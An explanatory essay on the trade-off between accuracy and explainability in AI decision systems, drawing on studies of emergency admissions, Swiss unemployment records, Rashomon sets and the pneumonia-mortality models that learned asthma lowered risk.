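# Accuracy versus explainability in the design of AI systems, and the values behind the choice

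## Accuracy, explainability and the values at stake

People who build AI systems for decisions about patients, defendants or borrowers usually have several candidate models for the same job. Some are more accurate, and others are easier to explain to the people who use them or live with the results. Researchers call this the trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and they disagree about how often it exists. Part of the dispute is statistical and concerns how much accuracy a developer loses by insisting on a model that people can understand. The rest is moral, because somebody has to decide how much a reason matters to the person affected by the decision.

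*Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Şakiroğlu and Çolak, 2026) compares models that predict, two hours after a patient arrives, whether that patient will need a ward bed or go home. The study used records of 387,407 visits to one American hospital and held back 77,481 of them for testing. One model adds up as many as 500 decision trees, and nobody can follow their joint effect. Another, an explainable boosting machine, gives each input its own curve, which a doctor can look at. The first model scored 0.8208 and the second scored 0.8168. The comparison used old records, and no hospital had to act on it, but a hospital that wanted such a tool would have to decide whether the extra 0.004 matters more than having curves that doctors can inspect.

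Those scores are AUCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen admitted patient above a randomly chosen discharged patient, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The black box therefore ranks about four more pairs in every thousand correctly.

Accuracy generally means how often a system's outputs are right on cases outside its training data, by a stated measure, and the choice of measure matters. At the cut-off the researchers chose, the curve-based model's yes-or-no predictions were right for 71% of test visits, while predicting that every patient would be sent home would have been right for 59%. "Right" here means that the prediction matched what the hospital's doctors did at the time, which may not have been what the patient needed. An AUC can also overstate how well a model performs. *Interpretable Machine Learning*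 (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from fertility medicine in which a sample full of obvious cases inflated the figure.

Explainability is the degree to which people can get true and usable reasons for a system's output. The most direct way to provide it is to use an interpretable model, whose form is simple enough that a person can read how it reaches each output. Examples include a short decision tree and a scorecard that adds a few points per risk factor. Rudin and colleagues stress that what counts as simple varies by field. For example, a model of patient records is easier to read when it uses few inputs, but an image classifier would not be clearer if it used only a few pixels.

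A black-box model is one whose workings people cannot follow. Developers who keep a black box often add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. Some of these methods fit a simple model to the black box's behaviour, and others highlight the parts of an image that mattered. Rudin and colleagues compare the highlighting kind to an estate agent who says only that the price came from the roof and the backyard. They have a stronger objection to the simple models, which must differ from the black box somewhere because a perfect copy would make the black box redundant. Wherever the two differ, the person affected may get a false reason for the output.

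### Complexity and secrecy

A model can be a black box because it is too complex to understand or because its owner keeps it secret, and the remedies for these two problems have little in common.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that an expert who could in principle understand a model may be unable to check it in practice, because it has more connections and weights than anyone can go through. Publishing every weight would therefore help very little. The developer has to choose a simpler model or attach a post-hoc explanation and accept its faults.

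Even a simple model, such as a six-line scorecard, is a black box to a defendant if the vendor keeps it secret. A single court order or contract clause would solve the problem, but better explanation software would not, because the obstacle is that the owner wants to conceal the model. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) treats explanation tools as an answer to complexity and calls deliberate secrecy hard to solve, adding that in some cases people may not want it solved.

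Both papers draw on a 2016 typology by the researcher Jenna Burrell, which also includes technical illiteracy, where only people with training can read the model. This problem can be addressed without changing the model. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) suggests wider education and independent experts who advise the people affected.

An organisation can choose complexity as well as secrecy. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that decision-makers choose the algorithm, and so control the degree of technical opacity. Because opacity can also shield them from accountability, the paper advises against taking their claims about it at face value.

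### How an explainable boosting machine works

The explainable boosting machine shows how far an interpretable model can go beyond a simple checklist. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released the first implementation. Its score is a sum:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms of the form f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

Here β₀ is a constant, each x is one input (such as age), and each f is a curve that the algorithm learns from data. The last terms cover pairs of inputs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For a yes-or-no outcome, the score is in log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of "yes" to the chance of "no". A standard formula converts the score to a probability.

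During training, the algorithm takes one input at a time, fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, and adds a fraction of that tree to the input's curve. It cycles through all the inputs this way, often thousands of times. Because a tree built on age can change only the age curve, all the age trees combine into a single step-shaped curve at the end. Nori and colleagues describe each finished curve as a lookup table, so a prediction is made by looking up the contribution of each of the patient's values and adding the contributions together.

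This example uses invented numbers and is small enough to work out by hand. The patient is 72 and takes eight medicines at home. Their lowest blood-oxygen reading was 91%, and their pulse pressure (the difference between the upper and lower blood-pressure readings) was 45.

| Term | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Constant | −0.4 |
| Age 72 | +0.5 |
| Eight home medicines | +0.3 |
| Lowest oxygen reading 91% | +0.8 |
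| Pulse pressure 45 | −0.2 |
| Pair: age 72 with oxygen 91% | +0.2 |
| **Total** | **+1.2** |

The probability of admission is 1 / (1 + e^−1.2), or about 77%. If the oxygen sensor had slipped and the true reading was 97%, the curve would add −0.1 and the pair term would add 0. The total would then fall to 0.1 and the probability to about 52%. A nurse with the table could find that error and work out how it changed the prediction.

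The real curves in the emergency study have similar shapes. Şakiroğlu and Çolak found that the contribution from the number of home medicines changes from negative to positive at five and levels off above fifteen, and that oxygen saturation below roughly 90–92% adds between 0.70 and 1.45 to the score. Pulse pressure raises the score when it is very narrow or very wide, which a straight line could not represent. Their model also includes ten pair terms.

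Reading a curve correctly still takes some medical knowledge. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) fitted such curves to intensive-care records and found that the risk of death peaks at moderately raised creatinine, a marker of kidney trouble, then falls sharply for patients with the highest levels. The sickest patients more often got continuous kidney-replacement treatment, so the curve mixes the effect of the illness with the effect of the care, and the fall does not mean that very high creatinine is protective. An interpretable model shows accurately how it computes a score, but not necessarily what causes the outcome.

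### The price of interpretability

Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, treat the trade-off as a curve. Pick a measure of complexity, such as the number of splits in a decision tree. For each permitted level, find the model with the lowest error. The resulting line tells a developer what one more split would buy. If the developer instead draws a single boundary, and says which models count as interpretable and which do not, the curve reduces to one number:

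price = (lowest error among interpretable models) − (lowest error among all models)

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analysed this quantity without defining "interpretable". They assume only that someone has marked out a subset of the models as acceptable without looking at the training data. The loss in accuracy then cannot be negative, because the full set includes every interpretable model, so its best model is at least as good as the best interpretable one. The loss is zero if the two tie.

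These lowest errors are for the whole population, but a developer has only a sample. With unlimited data, this distinction disappears for any family of models of limited capacity, because training converges on the best model in the set it searches. Requiring explainability then increases error by exactly the difference between the lowest errors. With limited data, there is also estimation error, which is how far the model that training picks falls short of the best one in the set. A larger and more flexible set has more ways to fit accidents of the sample, so its estimation error can be larger.

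Suppose, with invented figures, that the best possible model errs on 18% of patients and the best interpretable one on 19%. With a thousand training records, training over the full set of models might produce one that errs on 22%, four points above that set's best, while training over the interpretable set might produce one that errs on 20.5%, 1.5 points above its best. The interpretable model would then be more accurate, even though the best interpretable model has an error rate one point higher than the best model overall. With a million records, the shortfalls might shrink to 0.2 and 0.1 points, and the flexible model would be more accurate, with an error rate of 18.2% against 19.1%.

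So findings that interpretable models lose accuracy and findings that they gain it can all be correct, though they seem to contradict each other. Dziugaite and colleagues express the effect as a bound on estimation error that grows with the capacity of the set of models and shrinks with the square root of the number of records. Because this is a worst-case bound, it doesn't guarantee that the simpler model will do better in a particular case. They add that where a flexible black-box model can get almost everything right, its estimation error may shrink much faster, with the number of records rather than its square root, and the simpler set's advantage can vanish.

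Readable models can also be harder to compute. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that, for some kinds of short logical rule, no efficient algorithm can find a good rule in its readable form unless a widely doubted conjecture in complexity theory is true. An efficient algorithm can, however, find an equivalent rule in a long, unreadable form. A poor search method can therefore make readable models seem less accurate than they could be. Rudin and colleagues report that, on one classic test problem, a standard method from the 1980s produced a decision tree with 16 leaves that was right 69% of the time on new cases. A modern method that searches for the optimal tree found one with 9 leaves that was right 73% of the time.

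The emergency-department gap of 0.004 is also only an estimate of the performance lost by choosing an interpretable model. It compares two trained models on one measure, so it could be too high or too low. It also depends on which models count as interpretable. Şakiroğlu and Çolak tested a logistic regression too, in which each input can only push the score up or down in a straight line, and it reached 0.7420. A developer who accepted only straight-line models as interpretable would have estimated the loss at nearly 0.08, about twenty times as high.

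### The Rashomon set

Why should the price ever be close to zero? The best general argument concerns the number of good models that a data set allows. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often describe the same data about equally well, and named the effect after *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give incompatible accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

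R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f₀) + θ }

F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is model f's error on the training data, f₀ is the model with the lowest error, and θ is a tolerance the analyst chooses. If the best model errs on 20% of cases and θ is 0.05, every model that errs on 25% or fewer belongs to the set.

A large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. Semenova and colleagues illustrate this with 100,000 models, of which 1% are good. If 526 models drawn at random count as the simple ones, the chance that at least one of them is good exceeds 99%. If only 0.1% of the models are good, the same confidence takes more than 5,000 draws. Real interpretable models are not a random draw, so their main theorem relies on two conditions instead. First, the simple models must be spread through the larger collection, so that every good complex model has a simple one close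 by. Second, error must change smoothly, so that a model close to a good one is nearly as good. Under those conditions, the larger the Rashomon set, the more simple models it must contain.

Developers can rarely check the conditions directly. Semenova and colleagues offer an indirect test instead: run several standard algorithms, and if they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for an interpretable model is worth the trouble. Across 38 data sets, the larger sets did go with algorithms whose results fell within about five percentage points of each other. ("Large" is relative here. It meant something like 10⁻³⁷ percent of all the decision trees they considered.)

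The first reservation about this argument is that it delivers a model within a tolerance the analyst sets. Five points is generous, since it would allow nearly 3,900 extra mistakes on the 77,481 test visits in the emergency study. The second reservation is that not every problem may have a large set. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, traces large sets to noise, meaning outcomes that the inputs do not fully determine. Two patients with identical records may fare differently, and no model can predict the difference, so complex models gain little over simple ones. A photograph of a chair, by contrast, always shows a chair, and Rudin counts image recognition and language among the problems with little noise, where very complex neural networks dominate and the Rashomon effect may be weaker. Rudin and colleagues had earlier argued that interpretable networks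 can match black boxes on images as well, but that claim rests on particular experiments and has less theoretical support.

### Autonomy, dignity and contestability

Autonomy is a person's ability to direct their own life by their own reasons. It includes both making a choice, such as whether to have an operation, and understanding enough to make it.

Human dignity is the status every person has as someone to whom others owe reasons, and not merely an object to process. On this definition, people have dignity regardless of their abilities, their conduct or whether a decision goes their way.

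Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected. The patient with the slipped oxygen sensor has it only if, before the decision takes effect, she can learn that the reading influenced it and reach someone with the power to change it.

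## Why developers put accuracy first, and what an interpretable model costs

Accuracy is easy to measure. A developer trains the model on part of the data, runs it on the rest and averages the errors. Rival teams can do this separately and agree on which model is more accurate. Interpretability is much harder to define. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, a philosophical analysis of the trade-off, point out that researchers use the word for several different properties. Post-hoc explanations are also hard to compare. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, give the example of LIME, a popular method that explains one prediction at a time by fitting a simple model around it, and a related method called xLIME. Users have no agreed way to measure which method's explanation is more useful.

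Developers can count something simpler, such as the number of rules in a model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes algorithms that add a fixed penalty to the error for every rule. If the penalty is 0.01, the algorithm keeps an extra rule only when that rule removes at least one error per hundred training cases. Someone still has to choose the penalty, which the data cannot determine.

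Contests and benchmarks usually rank entries by one score on hidden test data. An entrant who gave up 0.004 of AUC for curves that doctors can read would drop down the ranking and get nothing for it. (The credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in 2018 that also asked for explanations, but that was unusual.)

Academic research has similar priorities. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and recorded the values each sentence promoted. Performance, generalisation and quantitative evidence were among the most frequent of the 59 values they identified. Only 15% of the papers connected their project to a societal need, and 1% discussed its negative potential. According to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), performance appeared in 87%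 of the papers in the first version of Birhane and colleagues' study. That paper also describes a feedback loop in which the emphasis on performance leads later researchers to pursue it over other aims.

Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), describes the method in more detail. The team analysed more than 3,500 sentences from papers published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Two people annotated 40% of the papers, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The counts therefore involved some judgement. Other researchers cited these papers heavily, so the sample is a good guide to what the field rewards. It is weaker evidence about companies, and it includes no papers after 2019.

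### Profit, secrecy and who pays for mistakes

A company that charges for each prediction needs customers who cannot make the prediction themselves, but they could if the model were just three rules on a page. Rudin considers this business incentive the one obstacle to interpretable models that only policy can remove.

One of Rudin's examples is BreezoMeter's air-quality model, which Google used during the 2018 California wildfires. It rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while several other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong because the model was proprietary. Rudin adds that the company might never have developed the technology if it had been required to disclose it, which could support either side of the debate.

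Some people defend secrecy by arguing that it stops people from gaming the model. Rudin replies that if people can game a system, its designers probably measured the wrong thing, since raising a credit score ought to require becoming more creditworthy. This seems right for only some inputs. For example, a fraudster who learned which answers trigger an inspection could change those answers and continue the fraud.

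The seller of a black box also loses little when the model is wrong. Rudin describes a prisoner who serves extra years because of a mistaken entry in a complicated risk score, while the company that built the score loses nothing. Interpretable models take more work to build. The computation is harder, someone has to know the field well enough to say what a readable model would look like there, and many organisations have no analyst with the training. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions this effort is small compared with the harm a flawed model can do. That is true for society as a whole, but a developer who pays for an analyst is mostly preventing harm to other people.

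Rudin suggests two rules that would change these incentives. The stronger rule would forbid black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task, so that buyers could see how much accuracy, if any, they would gain by giving up interpretability.

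Buyers might not object to a black box. FT Longitude, the research arm of the *Financial Times*, surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026 (EconoTimes, *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance*, 2026). Microsoft and the analytics company SAS sponsored the survey, which led to the report *Why AI at Scale Needs Governance at Speed*. Of the executives surveyed, 63% were willing to use a black box if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable alternative (Gibson, *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*, 2026).

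Press accounts differ on how firm this commitment was. EconoTimes writes that the executives "would consider" less transparent AI, while Noto (2026), in *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance*, writes that they "would choose" a black box. The black box's better performance was a premise of the question, so the answers show what executives want but are no evidence that black boxes deliver it. "Returns or liquidity" also benefit the bank and may have little to do with whether it judges a borrower correctly.

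The sponsors have an interest in the result too. SAS (2026) lists an AI-governance product that went on sale in Microsoft's marketplace in October, the month the survey came out. A finding that banks are careless about governance helps to sell that product. Still, 63% is high for an answer that many executives might have thought it wise to avoid. In the same survey, 77% named regulatory or compliance concerns as a reason for limiting autonomous decisions, so much of the restraint may come from outside the banks.

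### The belief that accuracy requires opacity

Many developers also believe they have no choice. The best-known statement of this view is *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), by Leo Breiman, the statistician who named the Rashomon effect. Breiman criticized statisticians for assuming that a simple equation had produced their data and then drawing conclusions from the equation even when it predicted badly, and preferred to judge algorithms by their predictions on new cases. Breiman gave a single decision tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A random forest, which takes a vote among many trees, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Breiman's advice was to pursue accuracy first and then try to understand why the model works.

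A serious argument for this was that a model that predicts badly is a poor guide to the world, however easy it is to read. But the same paper also introduced the Rashomon effect, which later became the main reason to doubt that accuracy and interpretability conflict.

In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, charted accuracy against explainability in its call for proposals on explainable AI. The chart put deep learning at the accurate but unexplainable end and decision trees at the other. Rudin objects that it was "not generated by any data", and neither axis has units. It is also unclear which algorithms a fair chart would include, since comparing a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would mostly measure 34 years of progress. A researcher can always create a trade-off by deleting parts of a complex model until it gets worse, but people don't build good interpretable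 models that way.

Rudin also objects that the chart assumes a fixed data set, which real projects rarely have. Rudin worked to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using repair tickets, manhole inspections and accounting records for cables dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Larger gains came from reading the models, noticing errors and false assumptions in the data, correcting them and training again. The most accurate models at the end of this process were simple ones. This is one researcher's account of one project, but the same process could plausibly help wherever the data are messy.

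The belief that accuracy must be traded for interpretability still persists. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, for instance, attributes the trade-off to the "intrinsic characteristics" of different kinds of model. Rudin thinks the belief partly sustains itself, because researchers who expect interpretable models to be less accurate do not try to build them, universities train students in deep learning instead, and software for interpretable methods stays poor.

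Grote and Buchholz know of no proof that the trade-off exists. They contrast it with a well-known conflict between two statistical definitions of fairness, which mathematicians have proved. The result from Dziugaite and colleagues is weaker than such a proof because it leaves open whether the loss of accuracy on a given problem is zero, tiny or large, which only experiments can determine.

### How large the gap is on tables

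INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes the broadest comparison, in which researchers at the business school INSEAD and Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp tested black-box and explainable models on nearly 100 benchmark data sets, from areas such as pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy prediction. For almost 70% of the data sets, a more explainable model was available with no loss of accuracy. Their standard for "explainable" was strict, because they held that people can follow a model of only about seven rules. The looser standard that admits explainable boosting machines might have raised the figure. But the explainable model was less accurate on about 30% of the data sets, and a developer cannot know beforehand whether a new problem will be one of these cases. The INSEAD researchers therefore recommend trying the simple model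 first and using it as the benchmark that a black box has to beat.

They also found that simple models tend to do well on noisy data, as one would expect from Rudin's argument about noise. They mention that analysts at Morgan Stanley had success with basic trading rules, such as buying shares that were cheap and had recently done badly, in companies that were not too large.

An average over many benchmarks leaves out a lot about any one decision. Räz (2025), in *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services*, looked closely at a single problem, which was predicting who would draw unemployment benefit in every one of their first twelve months out of work. The data were Swiss administrative records from 2014 to 2019, with between 164,000 and 181,000 cases a year and 57 inputs, including age, previous income and language skills. Räz trained each model on one year and tested it on the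 next, as an employment office would have to do, and did not touch the 2019 data until all the other experiments were over. These are the AUCs for four of the five models:

| Year tested | XGBoost (black box) | Random forest (black box) | Explainable boosting machine | Logistic regression | XGBoost's lead over the boosting machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.7750 | 0.7565 | 0.7681 | 0.7523 | 0.0069 |
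| 2016 | 0.7739 | 0.7560 | 0.7674 | 0.7496 | 0.0065 |
| 2017 | 0.7706 | 0.7518 | 0.7630 | 0.7482 | 0.0076 |
| 2018 | 0.7697 | 0.7490 | 0.7607 | 0.7443 | 0.0090 |
| 2019 | 0.7619 | 0.7435 | 0.7593 | 0.7589 | 0.0026 |

XGBoost, which here adds up the outputs of 500 decision trees, performed best every year. Räz concludes that Rudin's claim about the trade-off is not entirely correct. They disagree less than this suggests, because Rudin denies only that a trade-off is necessary and holds that the differences on such data are often insignificant. Whether XGBoost's advantage of three to nine more correctly ranked pairs per thousand is significant depends on how the office uses the ranking.

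In 2019, logistic regression almost caught up with the leading models, and Räz could not explain why. XGBoost's score fell by 0.0078 from the previous year, three times its remaining lead over the boosting machine, so whatever changed between those two years affected accuracy more than the choice between the two models did.

Räz notes that most employment agencies with a black box use a random forest, but it scored below the interpretable boosting machine in all five years. If that result holds elsewhere, these agencies gave up interpretability and got less accuracy than an interpretable model would have given them. The comparison puts the random forest at a slight disadvantage, though, because Räz tuned the boosting machine and XGBoost for this task but took the forest's settings from earlier work on the same data.

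The boosting machine's score depends on how readable Räz wanted the model to be. More pair terms would have improved the score, but Räz capped them at 30 so that a person could still go through them. Some curves were also hard to read. The curve for previous income had sudden drops and spikes that a specialist judged to be accidents of the data, and smoothing such curves reduced accuracy a little further. A version with only five inputs still reached an AUC of just under 0.74, about 0.03 below the full model. Fitting the boosting machines took only about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, compared with a few minutes for XGBoost, but someone also had to inspect the curves and decide which bumps reflected real patterns.

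Räz did not test foundation models for tables, a newer kind of black box. Developers train these models, such as TabPFN, on huge numbers of artificial tables before applying them to a real one. If such a model is more accurate than XGBoost on records like these, choosing the boosting machine sacrifices more accuracy than the table above suggests.

Whether black-box models outperform interpretable ones can also depend on the measure. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), compared both kinds on two public-policy problems: finding Portuguese students at risk of failing, and estimating house prices in King County, Washington, so that tax assessors would know which homes to inspect. The two kinds performed about equally well on general measures such as the share of correct answers. The black boxes did better on precision among the top 25%, which is the share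 of correct predictions among the quarter of cases that the model ranks highest. A school that can afford to tutor only a quarter of its students would care about that second measure, so a finding of "no difference" on the general measures would mislead it.

### Images, sound and language

All of these comparisons use tables in which each column means something to a person, such as an age or an income. Such tables are common. Bell and colleagues looked at about 80 projects listed by the organisation Data Science for Social Good and found that at least 75% used tables.

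A photograph has no such columns, and a single pixel means nothing by itself. INSEAD Knowledge lists face detection, image-based diagnosis, self-driving vehicles and generative AI among the uses where a black box may sometimes be the only feasible option. The strongest language models are all very large neural networks, and there is no good estimate of the accuracy gap for language. Grote and Buchholz leave language models out of their analysis because accuracy itself is unclear for them. When a model has been trained on much of the internet, it is hard to tell whether a correct answer came from a general ability or from memory.

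Some researchers have tried to build interpretability into neural networks for images. Grote and Buchholz describe a network for classifying masses in mammograms that compares parts of a new image with typical examples from its training, marks the areas it used and reports how similar they are to the examples. It is nearly as accurate as the best black boxes. They acknowledge, though, that "interpretable" means something different here. A radiologist can see which example the network matched, but cannot work through the calculation by hand as a nurse could with the emergency-department table.

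A black box's accuracy advantage on images may also be smaller than tests suggest. Rudin cites a neural network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which identified the type of machine and wasn't directly related to the patient's condition. Such a network can do well on test images from the same hospitals but badly after the equipment changes.

### Whether people understand interpretable models better

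The debate so far assumes that people find interpretable models easier to understand. Bell and colleagues tested this in a large user study with two interpretable and two black-box model types. Participants saw the profile of a student or a house and had to predict the model's output. In a second task, they also saw the output and had to name the input that had mattered most. The study collected 160 observations for each combination of policy problem and kind of model.

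Participants did about equally well with interpretable and black-box models, with no statistically significant differences. The best scores on both tasks went to people working with black boxes. One reason was that extra information sometimes confused people. Another was that participants who saw a decision tree often named the top input as the most important even when it was not, despite detailed instructions. Bell and colleagues conclude that there is no simple trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and that interpretable models have no automatic advantage.

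Grote and Buchholz describe similar experiments. In one from 2021, participants understood a simple model's predictions better but were no better at making decisions or correcting its mistakes. In one from 2024, people using interpretable models became overconfident and accepted obviously wrong outputs. If results like these held generally, there would be little point in giving up accuracy for interpretability.

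Grote and Buchholz are cautious about that conclusion. The participants in these experiments are usually students or online workers with no expertise and little incentive to answer correctly, and they are seeing the model for the first time. A caseworker who uses the same model every day for a year might learn to interpret it well, and no short experiment can rule that out.

Bell and colleagues' measure of explainability also has a problem. They define explainability as how well someone can predict and understand a model's output, but people can learn to predict a model's outputs without knowing the true reasons for any particular one, much as a commuter can predict a late train without knowing why it is late. The patient with the slipped oxygen sensor needs someone to find the wrong reading and work out what difference it made, and neither of the two tasks tests for that. The study is therefore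 good evidence against assuming that people understand a readable model, but much weaker evidence about whether such a model is easier to challenge.

### How the setting of use changes the choice

Grote and Buchholz argue that the conflict mostly disappears once a developer specifies what a model is for. In their definition, a trade-off exists only when someone is choosing between two aims that cannot both be satisfied, and the choice is hard because each option is better than the other in some relevant respect.

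The first condition fails when an interpretable model matches the best black box, as often happens with tabular data. The second fails when one aim clearly matters more. Their example is AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Accuracy is plainly the right priority for now, because biologists treat its predictions as hypotheses to check in the laboratory, and nobody yet understands the mechanism of protein folding well enough to build a simple model of it. Researchers may later be able to find out which parts of the network its predictions depend on most, and build a simpler network that performs nearly as well.

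A doctor using a readable but slightly less accurate model may do better than a doctor using a black box, because the doctor can see when the readable model has gone wrong and overrule it. The emergency department's 0.004 could be misleading, since it comes from comparing the models alone rather than doctors working with them. Grote and Buchholz mention this possibility but doubt that the evidence supports it yet, given the experiments in which people failed to catch a readable model's mistakes.

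Their argument is convincing for AlphaFold, partly because its predictions are about proteins rather than people who might want reasons. It is harder to apply to the Swiss jobseekers. Their records form a table with meaningful columns, so the first condition should fail, yet XGBoost performed best in all five years. The second condition fails only if one aim is clearly more important, and the people involved may disagree about that. A jobseeker may want to dispute a score, while the office wants to send its limited help to the right people. Specifying the setting reduces the loss of accuracy to a few pairs in a thousand, but the office still has to decide whether giving people true reasons is worth that loss.

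## The pneumonia study that set aside its most accurate model

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh and elsewhere tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home with antibiotics. Home treatment cost far less, and for low-risk patients it could also be safer, because people catch other infections in hospital. The researchers hoped a model could identify patients who could safely go home. Their most accurate model was a neural network, but they decided it was too risky to use on patients.

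### The data and the models

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients died. Each record had 46 inputs, such as age, breathing rate, blood tests and other illnesses. The team trained eight models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

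The researchers measured accuracy in a way that suited the decision. Each model selected the patients it rated most likely to survive, and the researchers counted how many of them had died. When the models selected about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of that group had died. Whether the models selected 10% or 60% of the patients, their error rates differed by no more than one percentage point. The models differed much more in size. One used nine inputs and ten numerical settings, while the neural network used all 46 inputs and about 600 weights.

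Retellings often quote a wider gap, an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network against 0.77 for logistic regression. Those figures come from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used data from a different set of 2,287 patients to predict death, severe complications and some kinds of admission to intensive care. The gap is weaker evidence for black boxes than it looks. Logistic regression had scored 0.829 with 800 training patients but dropped to 0.774 with 1,601, possibly because of how the team selected its inputs. A set of 35 readable rules scored 0.851, and the test on 686 patients showed no reliable difference between that and the best network's 0.863.

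### How the models learned that asthma lowers risk

The 1997 paper lists asthma among the inputs but does not report that any model linked it to lower risk. That detail comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper on the same problem by Caruana, Lou and colleagues. Rich Caruana had also worked on the original project.

Pneumonia is more dangerous for people with asthma than for most patients. Hospitals therefore usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The models' inputs included asthma but not intensive care, so an algorithm trained to predict death associated asthma with lower risk, and one of the project's rule-based models contained that rule.

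The rule was true of the records but dangerous as a guide to admission. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen to that person at home, but the records showed what had happened to people in hospital. To connect the two, Cooper and colleagues had explicitly assumed in 1997 that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home, but this was false for patients with asthma.

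Test accuracy could not reveal the problem, because the team had randomly split one set of records into training and test sets. Both sets of patients came from the same hospitals and got the same care. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthma patients die after intensive care and 25% would die at home. Among 300 test patients with asthma, 15 die. A model that gives each of them a 5% risk matches that count exactly, while a model that gives the figure the doctor needs, 25%, predicts 75 deaths and looks badly wrong. If the hospital adopts the first model and sends all 300 home, 75 of them die. A larger test set from the same hospitals would have made the dangerous model look even more trustworthy.

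### Why the team rejected the network

The team could delete a bad rule from the rule-based model. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the team could fix that by changing one weight. Caruana and colleagues were certain that the neural network had learned the pattern too. They inferred this from the other models and did not report finding it in the network.

They also knew of ways to repair the network, such as removing the asthma input or retraining it without the asthma patients, but they worried about what else it might have learned. If hospitals also gave pregnant women with pneumonia especially aggressive care, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody would have known to correct it. The team went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression.

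A black box can be partly inspected. Anyone with access to the network could have entered the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and compared the two scores, which would probably have exposed the asthma pattern. But this test only finds faults that somebody thinks to look for, and the team knew to look for this one because they had seen it in a readable model. The 46 inputs also form 1,035 possible pairs, any of which might interact in a dangerous way.

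Rejecting the network could also endanger patients, because a less accurate model may lead doctors to send home more people who then become seriously ill. On the 14,199 patients, the network's AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's. The team gave up this advantage because the network posed a risk they could not measure.

Cooper and colleagues argued in 2005 that small gains in accuracy matter a great deal. Their best network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, and five of those 394 had a dire outcome. The doctors had sent home 280, also with five dire outcomes. The same reduction in admissions at emergency departments across the United States would have saved an estimated $1.5 billion a year. But that estimate assumes that the 132 of the network's 394 patients who had been in hospital would have done just as well at home, and the asthma patients show how that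 assumption can fail.

### What the 2015 model exposed

Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the records of the 14,199 patients, using the same training and test split. They used an additive model with pair terms, the same kind of model as the explainable boosting machine.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model, no pairs | 0.854 |
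| Additive model, ten pairs | 0.858 |

The old neural network is not in their table. If its AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's, it was roughly 0.863, and the additive model closed more than two-thirds of the gap. Much of the improvement seems to have come from learning the shape of each curve from the data. In the 1990s, doctors had divided age and the other measurements into bands for logistic regression, and the additive model's AUC fell by about 0.01 when it used those bands.

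The new model also learned to lower the risk score for patients with asthma. Its asthma term is a graph with two positions, "no" and "yes", and an expert can set the term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. The expert has to use medical knowledge to decide how far to raise it, because the records can't show this. Deleting the asthma input and retraining might be worse than editing the graph, because the model could learn the same pattern from an input that often accompanies asthma, such as wheezing.

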